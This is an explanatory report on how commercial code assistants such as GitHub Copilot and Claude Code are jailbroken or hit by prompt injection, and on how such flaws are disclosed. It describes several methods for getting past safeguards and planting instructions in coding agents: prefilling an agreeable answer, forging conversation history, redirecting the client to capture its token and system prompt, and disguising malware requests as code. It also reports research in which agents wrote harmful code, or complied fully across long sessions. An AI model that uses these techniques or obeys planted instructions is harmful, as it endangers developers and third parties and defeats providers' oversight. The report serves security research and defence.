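# Jailbreak attacks on commercial code assistants: attack surfaces, disclosure and vendor responses

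## What is a code assistant, and what counts as a jailbreak of one?

A code assistant is a software product that uses a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to complete, write, edit or run code. Many now also work as coding agents. Given a task such as fixing a bug, a coding agent reads the project, runs commands and checks the results, often taking many steps without a person typing each one. A code assistant usually has two parts. The client runs on the developer's machine as an editor extension, a whole editor or a command-line tool. The hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the client calls it over the network.

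A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its provider's safeguards are meant to block, such as working malware. Some jailbreaks unblock only a single behaviour. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) uses the term "universal jailbreak" for one that works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. Journalists and security companies also use "jailbreak" much more loosely, for almost any trick that makes an AI product misbehave. For code assistants, this loose usage groups together problems that different people have to fix.

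### The main products and their owners

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, makes GitHub Copilot, which runs inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and several others. Anthropic makes Claude Code. OpenAI makes Codex, which comes as a command-line tool, a cloud service and a VS Code extension.

Cursor, an editor from a startup legally named Anysphere, announced that SpaceX had acquired it. The $60 billion deal closed on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. It rewrote the interface where users manage their agents but kept the software that coordinates them, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) explains, so a flaw that researchers found in Cursor may or may not still exist in Grok Build. Products appear below under the name they had when researchers reported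 the flaw.

The company that makes the client often does not make the model. When a Copilot user picks one of Google's Gemini models, GitHub sends the prompt to Google's cloud. Grok Build's terminal tool runs models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November but extended it for now. A researcher who gets Copilot to produce something harmful with a Gemini model has found a weakness in Google's model, GitHub's filters, or both, and it isn't obvious where to report it.

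### One request, from the editor to the model and back

When a developer asks why the login test is failing, the client sends far more than the question. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot Chat in an editor adds the name of the repository (the project's stored files and their history), the files the developer has open and the earlier conversation. It can also add a file of standing instructions stored in the project. Claude Code can draw on more. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the files in the folder where the developer starts it, the recent version history, notes from earlier sessions, and any command the developer could run.

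The model also receives the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's client assembles the input. It sends base instructions for the chosen model, a list of tools the model may call, and then a series of messages. These messages cover what the sandbox (limits the operating system enforces on commands) permits, any instructions from the developer or the project, the current folder, and finally what the developer typed. Each message has a role that sets how much weight its content should have, with system ranked highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening items and writes the system message, while the client supplies the tools and base instructions.

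This division of labour matters because users control the hardware the client runs on and can in principle see and change what it sends. A vendor that wants a rule to hold against its own users therefore has to enforce it on a server. Cursor kept more of the prompt assembly on its side, telling users in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that it built the final prompt on its own backend, even for people who used their own key from a model provider.

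The client also attaches a login token, a string of characters that proves which account is making the request. Copilot's requests then reach a proxy, a server between the extension and the model. The proxy confirms the login, limits how many requests an account can make, and runs security checks, according to Microsoft (2025). Elsewhere Microsoft says these checks screen for offensive language, irrelevant requests and jailbreak-style prompts before anything reaches the model, and its *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* places a toxicity filter after the proxy. In its own card, GitHub says only that Copilot Chat "may include" a content filter "at times". An outsider can't tell from these descriptions which requests go through which filter.

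The provider's server turns the package into one long text, and the model extends that text a small piece at a time. Two more safeguards apply at this stage. Safety training makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, and a separate, smaller model called a safety classifier may check the request or the answer and block what it classifies as harmful.

The model outputs either an answer for the developer or a request to use a tool, for example to run the failing test. The client runs the test, adds the result to everything it has sent so far, and calls the model again. Bolin points out that a single turn can contain hundreds of these tool calls. Any of them can bring in text that the developer has never read.

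The client runs its own checks before executing a command. VS Code asks whether the developer trusts a project folder, a check called workspace trust, and disables agents in untrusted folders, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. In a trusted folder, the traditional safeguard is a prompt asking the developer to approve a command before the agent runs it. That prompt is becoming less common. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, and the developer has to choose manual mode to bring back the prompts. This classifier protects the developer's machine, unlike the safety classifier that screens requests for the provider. Copilot has settings that skip confirmation even for destructive actions, which Microsoft's *Manage approvals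 and permissions* advises using only in a workspace the developer trusts.

Sandboxes fill part of the gap. Microsoft justifies them on the grounds that people who approve command after command stop looking closely at what they approve. But the VS Code sandbox covers only commands and the processes they start, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files go through separate permission checks. The sandbox also allows outbound network access unless someone restricts it. Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in command-running tool, and any tool the user connects from elsewhere has to supply its own protection.

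The checks along this path protect different people. The server's filters, the safety training and the safety classifier restrain the user to protect the provider and the public. Workspace trust, permission prompts and sandboxes protect the user from strangers and from the agent's mistakes. A developer who turns off the permission prompts on their own laptop may be unwise, but this doesn't count as a jailbreak.

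### Jailbreak, prompt injection and software flaw

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a hidden program that copies private messages off their partner's phone. The model refuses, so they disguise the request until it complies. This is a jailbreak because the user is working against the provider's policy. The client has worked as designed, and the person harmed is outside the conversation.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party works against the user by planting text in material that the assistant reads. For example, a developer might download a free code library and ask the agent to summarise it. If a stranger has hidden an instruction in the library's documentation for any AI reading it to send the developer's passwords to an outside address, the agent might send them, even though the developer asked for nothing forbidden.

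The name "prompt injection" is an analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data separate. Language models have no such separation, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, whoever wrote it. When Copilot runs in VS Code, the editor keeps the user's words, the system's messages and the output of tools in separate fields, but the server then combines them into a single text for the model, according to a researcher quoted by The Stack. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled system can do.

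A misled coding agent runs commands with the developer's own privileges, whereas a misled chatbot only produces bad text, which its user can ignore. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on Cursor and Copilot in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They planted 314 different instructions in files of coding rules, gave the assistants an ordinary task, and recorded the commands they executed. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, across several models and programming languages. The tests used 2025 versions of both products, so the rates are a poor guide to current versions, though the boundary that David C describes is still missing.

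An attacker can exploit an ordinary software flaw without misleading the model. For example, a client should ask whether the developer trusts a folder before running anything inside it, but through an oversight it might run a start-up script first. The attacker then only has to get the developer to open the folder. Liu and colleagues cite such a case in Claude Code, where a project's configuration file could run code before the trust question appeared.

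One incident can involve all of these. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model on their own account to get a program that steals passwords. They put the program in a public repository, along with a hidden instruction for coding agents to run it. A developer opens the repository, the agent follows the instruction, and the client fails to ask for approval before running an unknown program. The model's provider can try to block the jailbreak, and the client's maker can add the missing approval step. Neither company controls the hidden instruction, so they can only make such instructions less likely to work.

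Real cases also mix the categories. The Stack describes how planted text could make a VS Code tool, meant for testing local websites, send an authentication token to an outside site. The planted text was prompt injection, but it worked because of a flaw in the client, which let the tool visit outside addresses without asking for confirmation. VS Code users can now choose which tools a model may use, and they must confirm any reading or writing of files outside the project.

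*Claude Jailbreak Risk Has Moved Beyond Chat*, by the security company Penligent, collects incidents that people have called Claude jailbreaks. They include a bypass of the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a browser extension that trusted the wrong content, and a flaw that let Claude Code expose credentials. Headline writers understandably call all of these "jailbreaking", since from the outside each looks like an AI product doing something its maker forbids. Penligent calls the shared label convenient but imprecise, because updating a classifier does not fix a faulty extension.

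OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security. That doesn't help much in telling the two apart. The grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but the programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", objected to treating the two as the same in a March 2024 post. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints his test, which is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text together. If it hasn't, the attack isn't prompt injection. For code assistants, it also helps to ask who is attacking whom, because the answer usually shows who has to fix the problem.

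### How researchers report flaws, and why models fit the system badly

Software security has established routines for reporting flaws. The CVE catalogue is a public list of known software vulnerabilities, each with a number that anyone can cite. For example, the flaw that let Claude Code run code before the trust question is CVE-2025-65099. An entry normally names the affected product and versions, so customers can check whether their own copy is at risk.

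CVSS is the standard 0-to-10 score for how severe a vulnerability is. It is based on the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much the attacker can then read, alter or shut down.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the delay is usually a few months. They trace the practice to CERT/CC, a US centre that has received reports since 1988 and coordinates fixes when a flaw affects several vendors. In a bug bounty programme, a vendor pays for reports within a published scope, and many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from theirs.

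These routines suit a client well because anyone can install the old and new versions and check that only the old one has the flaw. Fixes to a hosted model are harder to verify. Its answers vary from run to run, so a jailbreak that works on Monday may fail on Tuesday even though nothing has been repaired. Penligent cites figures from the US standards agency NIST showing that, in a simulated test of planted instructions, average success rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after repeated attempts. It is therefore unclear whether a technique that now fails four times in five has been fixed. The provider may also have changed the model or its filters in the meantime, and outsiders have no old copy to test against.

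Severity is also hard to score, because CVSS measures damage to a computer system, and when a model explains how to make a nerve agent, every computer involved is working normally. Repairs are less certain too, because an attacker can reword a blocked request in endless ways. One technique may work on several companies' models, while a CVE entry normally describes a flaw in a particular product. An advantage of hosting is that a change on the provider's servers reaches every user at once, while a repaired client protects only the people who install the update.

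The older system may still be useful for models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure, with a neutral body in the role that CERT/CC plays for software. The NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute have also said that bug bounties could help against safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

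## What did the Copilot reports of January 2025 find?

In January 2025 Apex Security, a startup that sold security products for AI systems, published two ways for developers to get past the limits on their own copy of GitHub Copilot. One exploited the hosted model and the other the client. Nelson reported both in *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot*, an article for the trade publication Dark Reading that included comments from both companies. Apex considered both findings vulnerabilities, but GitHub did not accept that either was.

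### The first finding: starting the model's answer for it

Copilot completes code by proposing what should come next in the developer's file, which can hold any text, including a conversation between a user and an assistant. Fufu Shpigelman, the Apex researcher behind both findings, showed a file containing such a conversation, in which the user asked for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Copilot filled in the assistant's reply with a refusal. But the developer could edit that refusal like any other text in the file, and when it was replaced with an agreeable opening, Copilot continued from there and helped.

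Apex's director of product management, Oren Saban, describes the finding a little differently in Cyber Defense Magazine's *Why Securing Prompts Will Never Be Enough*. Saban says the agreeable word came at the start of the developer's own question, and Copilot then wrote code for attacking a database, which it had refused to do without that word. GBHackers' *GitHub Copilot Vulnerability Exploited to Train Malicious AI Models* (2025) follows this version and adds that Copilot explained how to set up fake Wi-Fi networks and, in another exchange, talked about wanting to become human.

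The difference matters because in Nelson's version the developer writes the beginning of Copilot's answer instead of just asking a friendlier question. Apex may well have seen both. Both versions rest on examples, not success rates, so they show that Copilot could fail in this way but give little indication of how often it did.

### Why the first words matter so much

The pieces of text that a model adds one at a time are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

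P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them. If someone supplies the first two tokens, the first two factors drop out of the calculation and the model starts generating at the third token.

This problem is worse because safety training mostly changes the first few factors, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the same models before that training. In a harmful answer, the two versions' predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that.

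The researchers also wrote the opening of the models' answers themselves. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to about 69% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2% when the researchers made it begin with a short apology and refusal. When they made the safety-trained models begin with more and more of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over half.

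Qi and colleagues trace this to how safety training works. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. Later in training, when the model is rewarded for its own answers, it soon begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal. Because it almost never produces a harmful beginning, training almost never penalizes it for continuing one. When the researchers added training examples that begin harmfully and then refuse, the models often resisted these attacks better.

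In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested whether an agreeable opening hides the harm in a request, using small models with downloadable weights. In one model, the opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%, yet a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity still classified the requests as harmful. Kwon points out that the detector's result partly follows from the setup, because the model processes the request before it reaches the opening.

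In a second, more informative experiment, Kwon stopped a model from drawing on the supplied opening while it wrote the early part of its answer, and harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Because this model had no safety training to disable, the opening must have worked through ordinary text continuation, the same ability that lets Copilot finish a function the way the developer began it. Two larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, still refused 24% and 15% of the time under the same attack.

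Some providers have blocked the most direct method, in which a program supplies the start of the model's answer. Their servers used to allow this, and developers found it useful for controlling the answer's format. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested 11 models in 2026 and found that every one that accepted a supplied opening was at least partly vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5% and 15.7%. Trend Micro sells a scanner for this weakness. OpenAI's own service rejects such requests. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who would have liked to offer the feature but said "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Anthropic dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but didn't give a reason in its *Claude Platform* (2026) release notes.

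This check wouldn't have stopped the version Nelson describes, because it looks at which messages a request labels as the assistant's, and an imaginary conversation inside a code file has no such labels. A completion tool also can't refuse to continue the text before the cursor, since that is its only function.

A separate filter is more likely to work. Kwon notes that a filter that reads only the request is not affected by anything added to the answer. In a code file, however, the request and the fake opening of the answer are in the same text, so the filter would have to find the request inside the file or check what the model writes. Other researchers are still trying to repair the model. *J-Anchor* (2026), for example, tries to restore the refusals that a fake opening suppresses.

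### The second finding: a client that sent its secrets elsewhere

Apex changed a setting in Copilot's client so that it sent its requests to Apex's own server. The client did not check that the server was GitHub's. The requests contained the login token, the system prompt, the developer's question and the earlier conversation. According to Nelson, Apex then used the token to call OpenAI's models directly, with no usage limits and no extra charge. GBHackers mentions o1, an advanced OpenAI model at the time, among the models Apex could reach. Shpigelman also told Nelson that a user could rewrite the system prompt in transit, which would avoid having to get around the model's restrictions through later prompts. Saban says a user could remove the system prompt entirely.

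Reports differ on what the token was. Nelson describes it as the credential Copilot used with OpenAI. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot Jailbreak Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft's security team replied that tokens belong to licensed Copilot accounts. Microsoft's reply fits better with its description of the product, in which the client logs in to a proxy and the proxy passes requests on to the model. If the reply is right, Apex used a valid Copilot account in a way GitHub hadn't intended, rather than getting into OpenAI from outside.

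### Why a client can't keep secrets from its owner

Encryption protects the traffic between the client and the server from outsiders, but the user owns the machine the client runs on. The client must hold a token in usable form to send it, and anyone with full control of the machine can read it too. Hiding the token better slows down a user looking for it but can't make it inaccessible while the client still uses it.

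Rules enforced by the client have the same weakness. Suppose a client stops after 50 questions a day, or attaches to every request a system prompt that forbids malware. The user can alter the client, or write a small program that sends similar requests without the limit or the system prompt. The server receives only the message, so it can't reliably distinguish a good enough imitation from a request sent by the vendor's own software.

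An employer that manages its staff's laptops can lock settings and stop people installing other software, so employees may find it fairly hard to get around a rule enforced in the client. The vendor relies on the employer for this protection and doesn't have it when people use their own computers.

One repair that Cyber Security News lists is certificate pinning, where the client accepts only a server that can prove a particular identity. This would stop casual redirection and help a developer whose traffic somebody else was trying to capture, but a determined user can remove it because it runs on the user's machine. Two other suggestions, restricting the network addresses where a token works and flagging odd patterns of use, run on the server and don't depend on the user's cooperation.

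GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* recommends that users send their own traffic through a local proxy as the best way to learn what the model receives. Any interested user can therefore read a system prompt in that traffic, so a vendor shouldn't put anything in it that has to stay secret.

For a product like Copilot, the server should check which models the account may use and its usage so far on every request. It should also add any mandatory instructions itself and filter requests and answers, regardless of any filtering the client is supposed to have done. Checks that protect the developer from other people, such as asking whether to trust a project folder, can stay in the client because the developer has little reason to bypass them.

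Providers also need to check the conversation history. In *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, points out that most providers don't store conversations and rely on the client to send the history back each time. A user can therefore insert a reply that the model never gave, in which it has already agreed to help. Russinovich reports that this worked on most leading systems, counting a task as a success if any of up to five attempts succeeded. Providers can prevent this by keeping the history on the server, or by signing it with a key that only they hold so that the server can detect changes. He says that Microsoft's Copilot chat product isn't exposed because it keeps its history on the server, but the GitHub Copilot client that Apex examined sent earlier prompts and answers with each request.

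Anthropic has since introduced a check of this type, for a different reason. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that users were editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could then use to train rival models. The server now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages match those that produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they don't. This applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

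A modified client can't switch off this rule, but the rule would only partly address what Apex found. The server compares the conversation with its own earlier state, so a user who replaced the system prompt before the first message would pass the check. Developers can also choose to have the old reasoning removed and send the edited conversation anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe an optional feature, also from November, that keeps conversations on the server. Anthropic presents it as a way to make long conversations faster.

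### Vulnerability or abuse?

GitHub described the first finding to Dark Reading as "off-topic chat responses" and the second as an "abuse issue". GBHackers reports that GitHub rated the redirection finding "informative" because it required an active Copilot licence.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since in the reported tests Apex used its own client and account and didn't reach any other customer's code or data. Cyber Security News warns that companies could face stolen source code and six-figure bills, but an attacker would first need somebody else's token to cause either, for example by changing the setting on that person's machine. A flaw that let a stranger get that token would be different and more serious, and Apex's reported demonstration didn't include one.

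Even so, "off-topic" is a poor description of the first finding. It fits the musings about becoming human, but a keylogger is a program, and Copilot is meant to write programs. GitHub could more reasonably have called this a failure of the model's safeguards, with no single faulty line of code to repair. That would have kept it out of the category of software flaws without implying that it was minor.

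Whether "abuse" is a fair description of the second finding depends on what the token gave access to. If it gave access only to models and usage the account already had, Apex had done little more than remove the client's wrapping, and "abuse" seems fair. If it gave access to models or usage the account hadn't paid for, the server was failing to check what the account was entitled to. Security engineers would normally call that an authorisation flaw, even though the loss falls on the vendor and its suppliers. Nelson's and GBHackers' accounts point to the second possibility, but both rely on Apex for the details. GitHub's position has barely changed since. Under its current bounty rules, reports of getting more Copilot usage than one paid for are "handled as abuse through support".

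Apex had a commercial interest in the remedy it proposed. Its co-founder Tomer Avni told Nelson that a model "can always be manipulated" and that companies therefore need an independent security layer, which is the type of product Apex sold. Its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose models could be accessed with the captured token. Tenable (2025), a larger security company, announced in May 2025 that it intended to buy Apex. These interests are a reason for caution about the remedy, but they don't cast doubt on the demonstrations, and GitHub's published reply didn't deny that either behaviour occurred. A security product may help an employer supervise its staff, but it has no effect on a user who works alone and doesn't install it.

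GitHub promised in its reply to do further work on harmful outputs and on preventing abuse "such as the one described in Issue 2", which was the redirection. It didn't announce a specific fix for either finding, and there is no public confirmation that it later made one.

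## Why do models write in code what they refuse in chat?

Apex showed that Copilot could write a keylogger it had just refused to write, but published no success rates. Academic researchers have measured this gap between chat and code, first in completion tools and more recently in coding agents that work through a whole project. The researchers offer three explanations.

One explanation is that safety training covers little code. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a model learns to read and write from a vast range of text, including code, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse, which they call mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds the hypothesis that a model able to resist several ways of disguising a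 request separately may still fail when an attacker combines them.

Wei and colleagues also argued that models have competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and penalise it for refusing harmless instructions, so a request can make these aims conflict. A coding agent may be more inclined to help because its job is to complete tasks, such as finishing a half-written function or fixing a failing test.

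The last explanation applies to longer tasks, where an agent that considers one step at a time may never see a step it would refuse. For example, a program that lists someone's files, copies them and sends the copies to another computer could be a backup tool or spyware, and no single step shows which it is.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If thin training on code were the whole cause, a single request written as code should get past a refusal. If the cause were harm spread over many steps, only a long session should work.

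### Completion tools in 2024

In an early test, *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compared Copilot and Amazon Q with three of OpenAI's general models. GPT-4 wrote 80 forbidden questions, 20 each on illegal content, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. The researchers put the questions into code files for the tools to complete, ran each test five times, and had GPT-4 judge the results against OpenAI's usage policy.

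Cheng and colleagues' most effective method succeeded 99.4% of the time against Copilot, 46.3% against Amazon Q, 23.8% against GPT-4 and 36.5% against GPT-4o. They blame safety training aimed at ordinary language, and the speed at which completion tools must respond, which leaves little time for checks.

However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the product from that of the model inside it. Copilot's completions then ran on a version of Codex, an older OpenAI model that shares its name with today's product. GPT-3.5, another older model, gave harmful answers 68.3% of the time without a code assistant. Much of the effect also came from supplying the first word of the answer, as Apex later did. Without that word, Copilot's rate fell from 99.4% to 7.5%.

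### Does the form of the request matter by itself?

Many of those questions had nothing to do with programming and were only wrapped in code. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for actual malware. Each of its 160 requests gave a function's name and a description of what it should do, a format programmers use every day. GPT-4 refused 14% of them and GPT-4o 19%, although models like these normally reject requests for malware in plain language. Guo and colleagues suggest that safety training covers code formats less well, and that the detail in the requests also made the models more likely to comply. But Anthropic's Claude Opus refused 99%, so a model can learn to refuse requests in this form.

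The other half of *RedCode* found the opposite. It asked agents to carry out risky operations, such as deleting an important system file, and presented each operation both in code and in plain language. The agents refused the plain-language versions less often. Guo and colleagues think this is because code shows the dangerous command directly, whereas an agent has to interpret a description before anything dangerous appears. Later papers sometimes reverse this result and cite *RedCode* as showing that agents accept risky operations more readily in code.

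Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *SpecCloak*. They gave 104 of the malware tasks from *RedCode* to five small models with downloadable weights. The models refused between 74% and 100% of the tasks when they were written in plain language. When the researchers rewrote the same tasks as engineering specifications, refusals fell to between 0% and 9%, even with the suspicious words left in. Removing those words from the plain-language versions reduced refusals less, to between 38% and 66%, so keyword spotting explains only part of the gap.

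Chen and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. The specifications shifted it towards the pattern that appears when a user wants code instead of an explanation. When the researchers pushed the activity along the overall difference between code requests and explanation requests, the models stopped refusing. They note that they haven't shown that the shift towards code is what lowers refusals, because the specifications also changed the request's length, the role given to the model and the output requested, and any of these could matter.

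A model that doesn't refuse may still produce nothing useful. About half of one model's answers to the specifications were broken text when the suspicious words were removed. In a separate test on eight models, including commercial ones, Chen and colleagues ran the resulting programs in an isolated environment and counted only those that did what was requested. The average success rate was 29%.

The harmful purpose can also appear outside the instruction, where a check that reads only the instruction would miss it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave models a harmless-looking instruction and put the harmful purpose in the accompanying project text. This got past refusals more often than an open request did.

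Perhaps the most direct evidence of a gap between chat and code refusals comes from an unpublished test of 13 coding models by Young and Moody (2026). They mention it in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of 13 collections of malicious-code requests. The models nearly always refused to explain something harmful but were more willing to write the matching program. The difference in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, so some models had almost no gap. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that a single refusal rate for both kinds of request hides this difference. It also argues that coding models should meet a higher standard than chatbots because a single lapse does more damage.

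Training a model specifically for code doesn't seem to make it safer or more dangerous. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 harmful programming requests, called Hammurabi's Code, and tested them on 70 models that cost no more than $1.60 per million tokens. Only three were code models, and none was notably safer or more dangerous than the rest. Larger models gave harmful answers somewhat less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.27).

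Ranking products by comparing figures from different studies would be a mistake. Young and Moody found that the 13 collections ranged from 100 to 12,662 requests and measured different things under the same name. None reported a standard statistic for how much judges agreed on what counted as a refusal.

### What changes when an agent does the work

A coding agent usually starts from an existing project. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the existing code affects what agents will write. They gave agents either an empty folder with a request for malware, a single malicious file with a piece missing, or a malicious project of many files with one function missing. The table shows how often each model produced harmful code.

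| Model | Empty folder | One file | Many files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 88% | 91% |
| o1 | 23% | 53% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 94% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 74% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 53% | 45% |
| Average of these six | 54% | 71% | 74% |

The two models that were most cautious in an empty folder, GPT-4.1 and o1, became much less cautious when the folder already contained the malware. Saha and colleagues think the existing code makes the request look like ordinary code completion. They think the figures for Mistral and Llama fell because these models often failed to fill in the missing code correctly.

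The tasks aren't equivalent, though. In an empty folder the agent writes the whole program, while in the other two settings the attacker already has most of it. The researchers used an uncensored model to write the larger projects, and an attacker with such a model might not need to jailbreak anything. Many of the harmful programs also failed to run. Averaged over the same six models, 28% of attempts in an empty folder produced a harmful program that ran to completion, compared with 4% for the single file and 31% for the larger project.

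Saha and colleagues gave openly malicious requests to the same models with and without agent software around them. With the software, the models produced harmful code 1.6 times as often on average. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 35% to 73%. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 34% to 15%, partly because it often asked for clarification and nobody was there to answer.

From the logs, most models seem to have got worse because the agent software had no check that treated a refusal as final. When a model refused at first, the software automatically told it to carry on, and the model then often reinterpreted the job as a demonstration and finished it. This fits the idea of competing objectives, but it means the agent software is also partly at fault, and its makers can change it without retraining the model.

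The clearest evidence for harm hidden across steps comes from agents that operate a desktop computer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 300 tasks. These were not jailbreaks, because every instruction was harmless and the danger came from what the agent encountered or caused while carrying it out. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. The rate rose to 92.7% when another model split the work into subtasks for Claude. Refusals came mostly in the first few steps. Even when the researchers rejoined the subtasks, Claude couldn't work out what the user had originally wanted.

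### The 2026 test of Copilot

*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, July 2026) compared single requests with a long session on a commercial code assistant, which none of the experiments above did. Kumar and Maple, of the Alan Turing Institute, used Copilot in VS Code at its default settings between 2 April and 22 June, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

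They chose 204 harmful requests from three public collections. Hammurabi's Code supplied 78, all about programming. HarmBench supplied 75 and AdvBench 51, and these cover harmful behaviour more broadly. With four models, this gave 816 pairs of model and request, and Kumar and Maple tried every pair under four conditions:

- **Direct chat.** They typed the request into Copilot's chat.
- **Data file.** They asked the model to read the request from a file and answer it.
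- **Single code edit.** They asked the model, in one step, to change some code so that it contained the request and a harmful answer.
- **Full session.** The requests came up as material in a longer programming task, and the model wrote its answers into the project's code. Kumar and Maple followed a fixed script and supplied the questions but none of the answers.

An answer counted as a success only if it was specific, actionable and did what the request asked. Refusals, safe alternatives, general discussion, partial answers and warnings alone all counted as failures, which makes this rule stricter than counting every non-refusal as a success. After checking the full-session answers themselves, Kumar and Maple gave all 816 to two expert evaluators, who worked independently and didn't know which model had written which answer.

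Each of the three baseline conditions produced 8 successes out of 816, or about 1%. In each condition, four came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, two from Gemini 3.5 Flash and one from each Claude model. All of these successes were on Hammurabi's Code. In the full session, the models gave harmful answers all 816 times, and both evaluators marked every answer as a success.

The single code edit is the most informative baseline. It produced exactly as many harmful answers as chat did, but it should have produced far more if these models had never learned to refuse in code. A lack of refusal training on code may explain the results for the small models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it can't be the whole explanation here. It could still play some part, because the harmful request was explicit in the code edit, while Chen and colleagues' specifications looked like ordinary engineering documents. Claude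 and Gemini might do worse against a single, better-disguised request.

Hidden harm is not a good explanation either, because in the full session the model wrote harmful answers next to the questions they answered, so the harm was visible in the step that produced it. The earlier work in the session seems to have changed how the model treated the request more than it concealed the harm. Kumar and Maple suggest that once a harmful question is part of a job, declining it looks like a failure to finish the work. This version of competing objectives seems the most plausible of the three explanations for this result. But the full session differed from the baselines in its length, its stated purpose and its emphasis on improving a score. Kumar and Maple didn't remove these one at a time, so it is not yet known which of them led the model to comply.

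### How much weight the result can bear

None of the 816 answers was a refusal. If they had been independent trials, the true refusal rate would very probably be below 0.4%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. But they weren't independent, because Kumar and Maple usually had the models write answers in small batches within a session, and a model that has just written several harmful answers is more likely to write another. The method's reliability should therefore be judged by the number of separate sessions, which was much smaller than 816.

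The evaluators' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. They saw only answers from the full session, with no refusals or harmless answers to test whether they could tell the difference. Because both evaluators gave every answer the same label, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance can't be calculated. They also judged the answers only by reading them. Saha and colleagues found that only about half of the harmful programs their agents wrote in an empty folder ran, so some of the 816 answers might not work.

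None of this comes close to explaining a jump from 1% to 100%. Even if the evaluators had been wrong about a third of the answers, the gap would still be very large. It is reasonable to conclude that a long session made these models far more willing to help, though the exact figure of 100% is less certain.

It is much less certain how far the result extends beyond Copilot. Kumar and Maple tested only Copilot, with models from two companies, neither of them OpenAI. The weakness could lie in the models, in the way Copilot runs them, or in the combination. Kumar and Maple propose running the same session in another code assistant, which would help to separate these possibilities.

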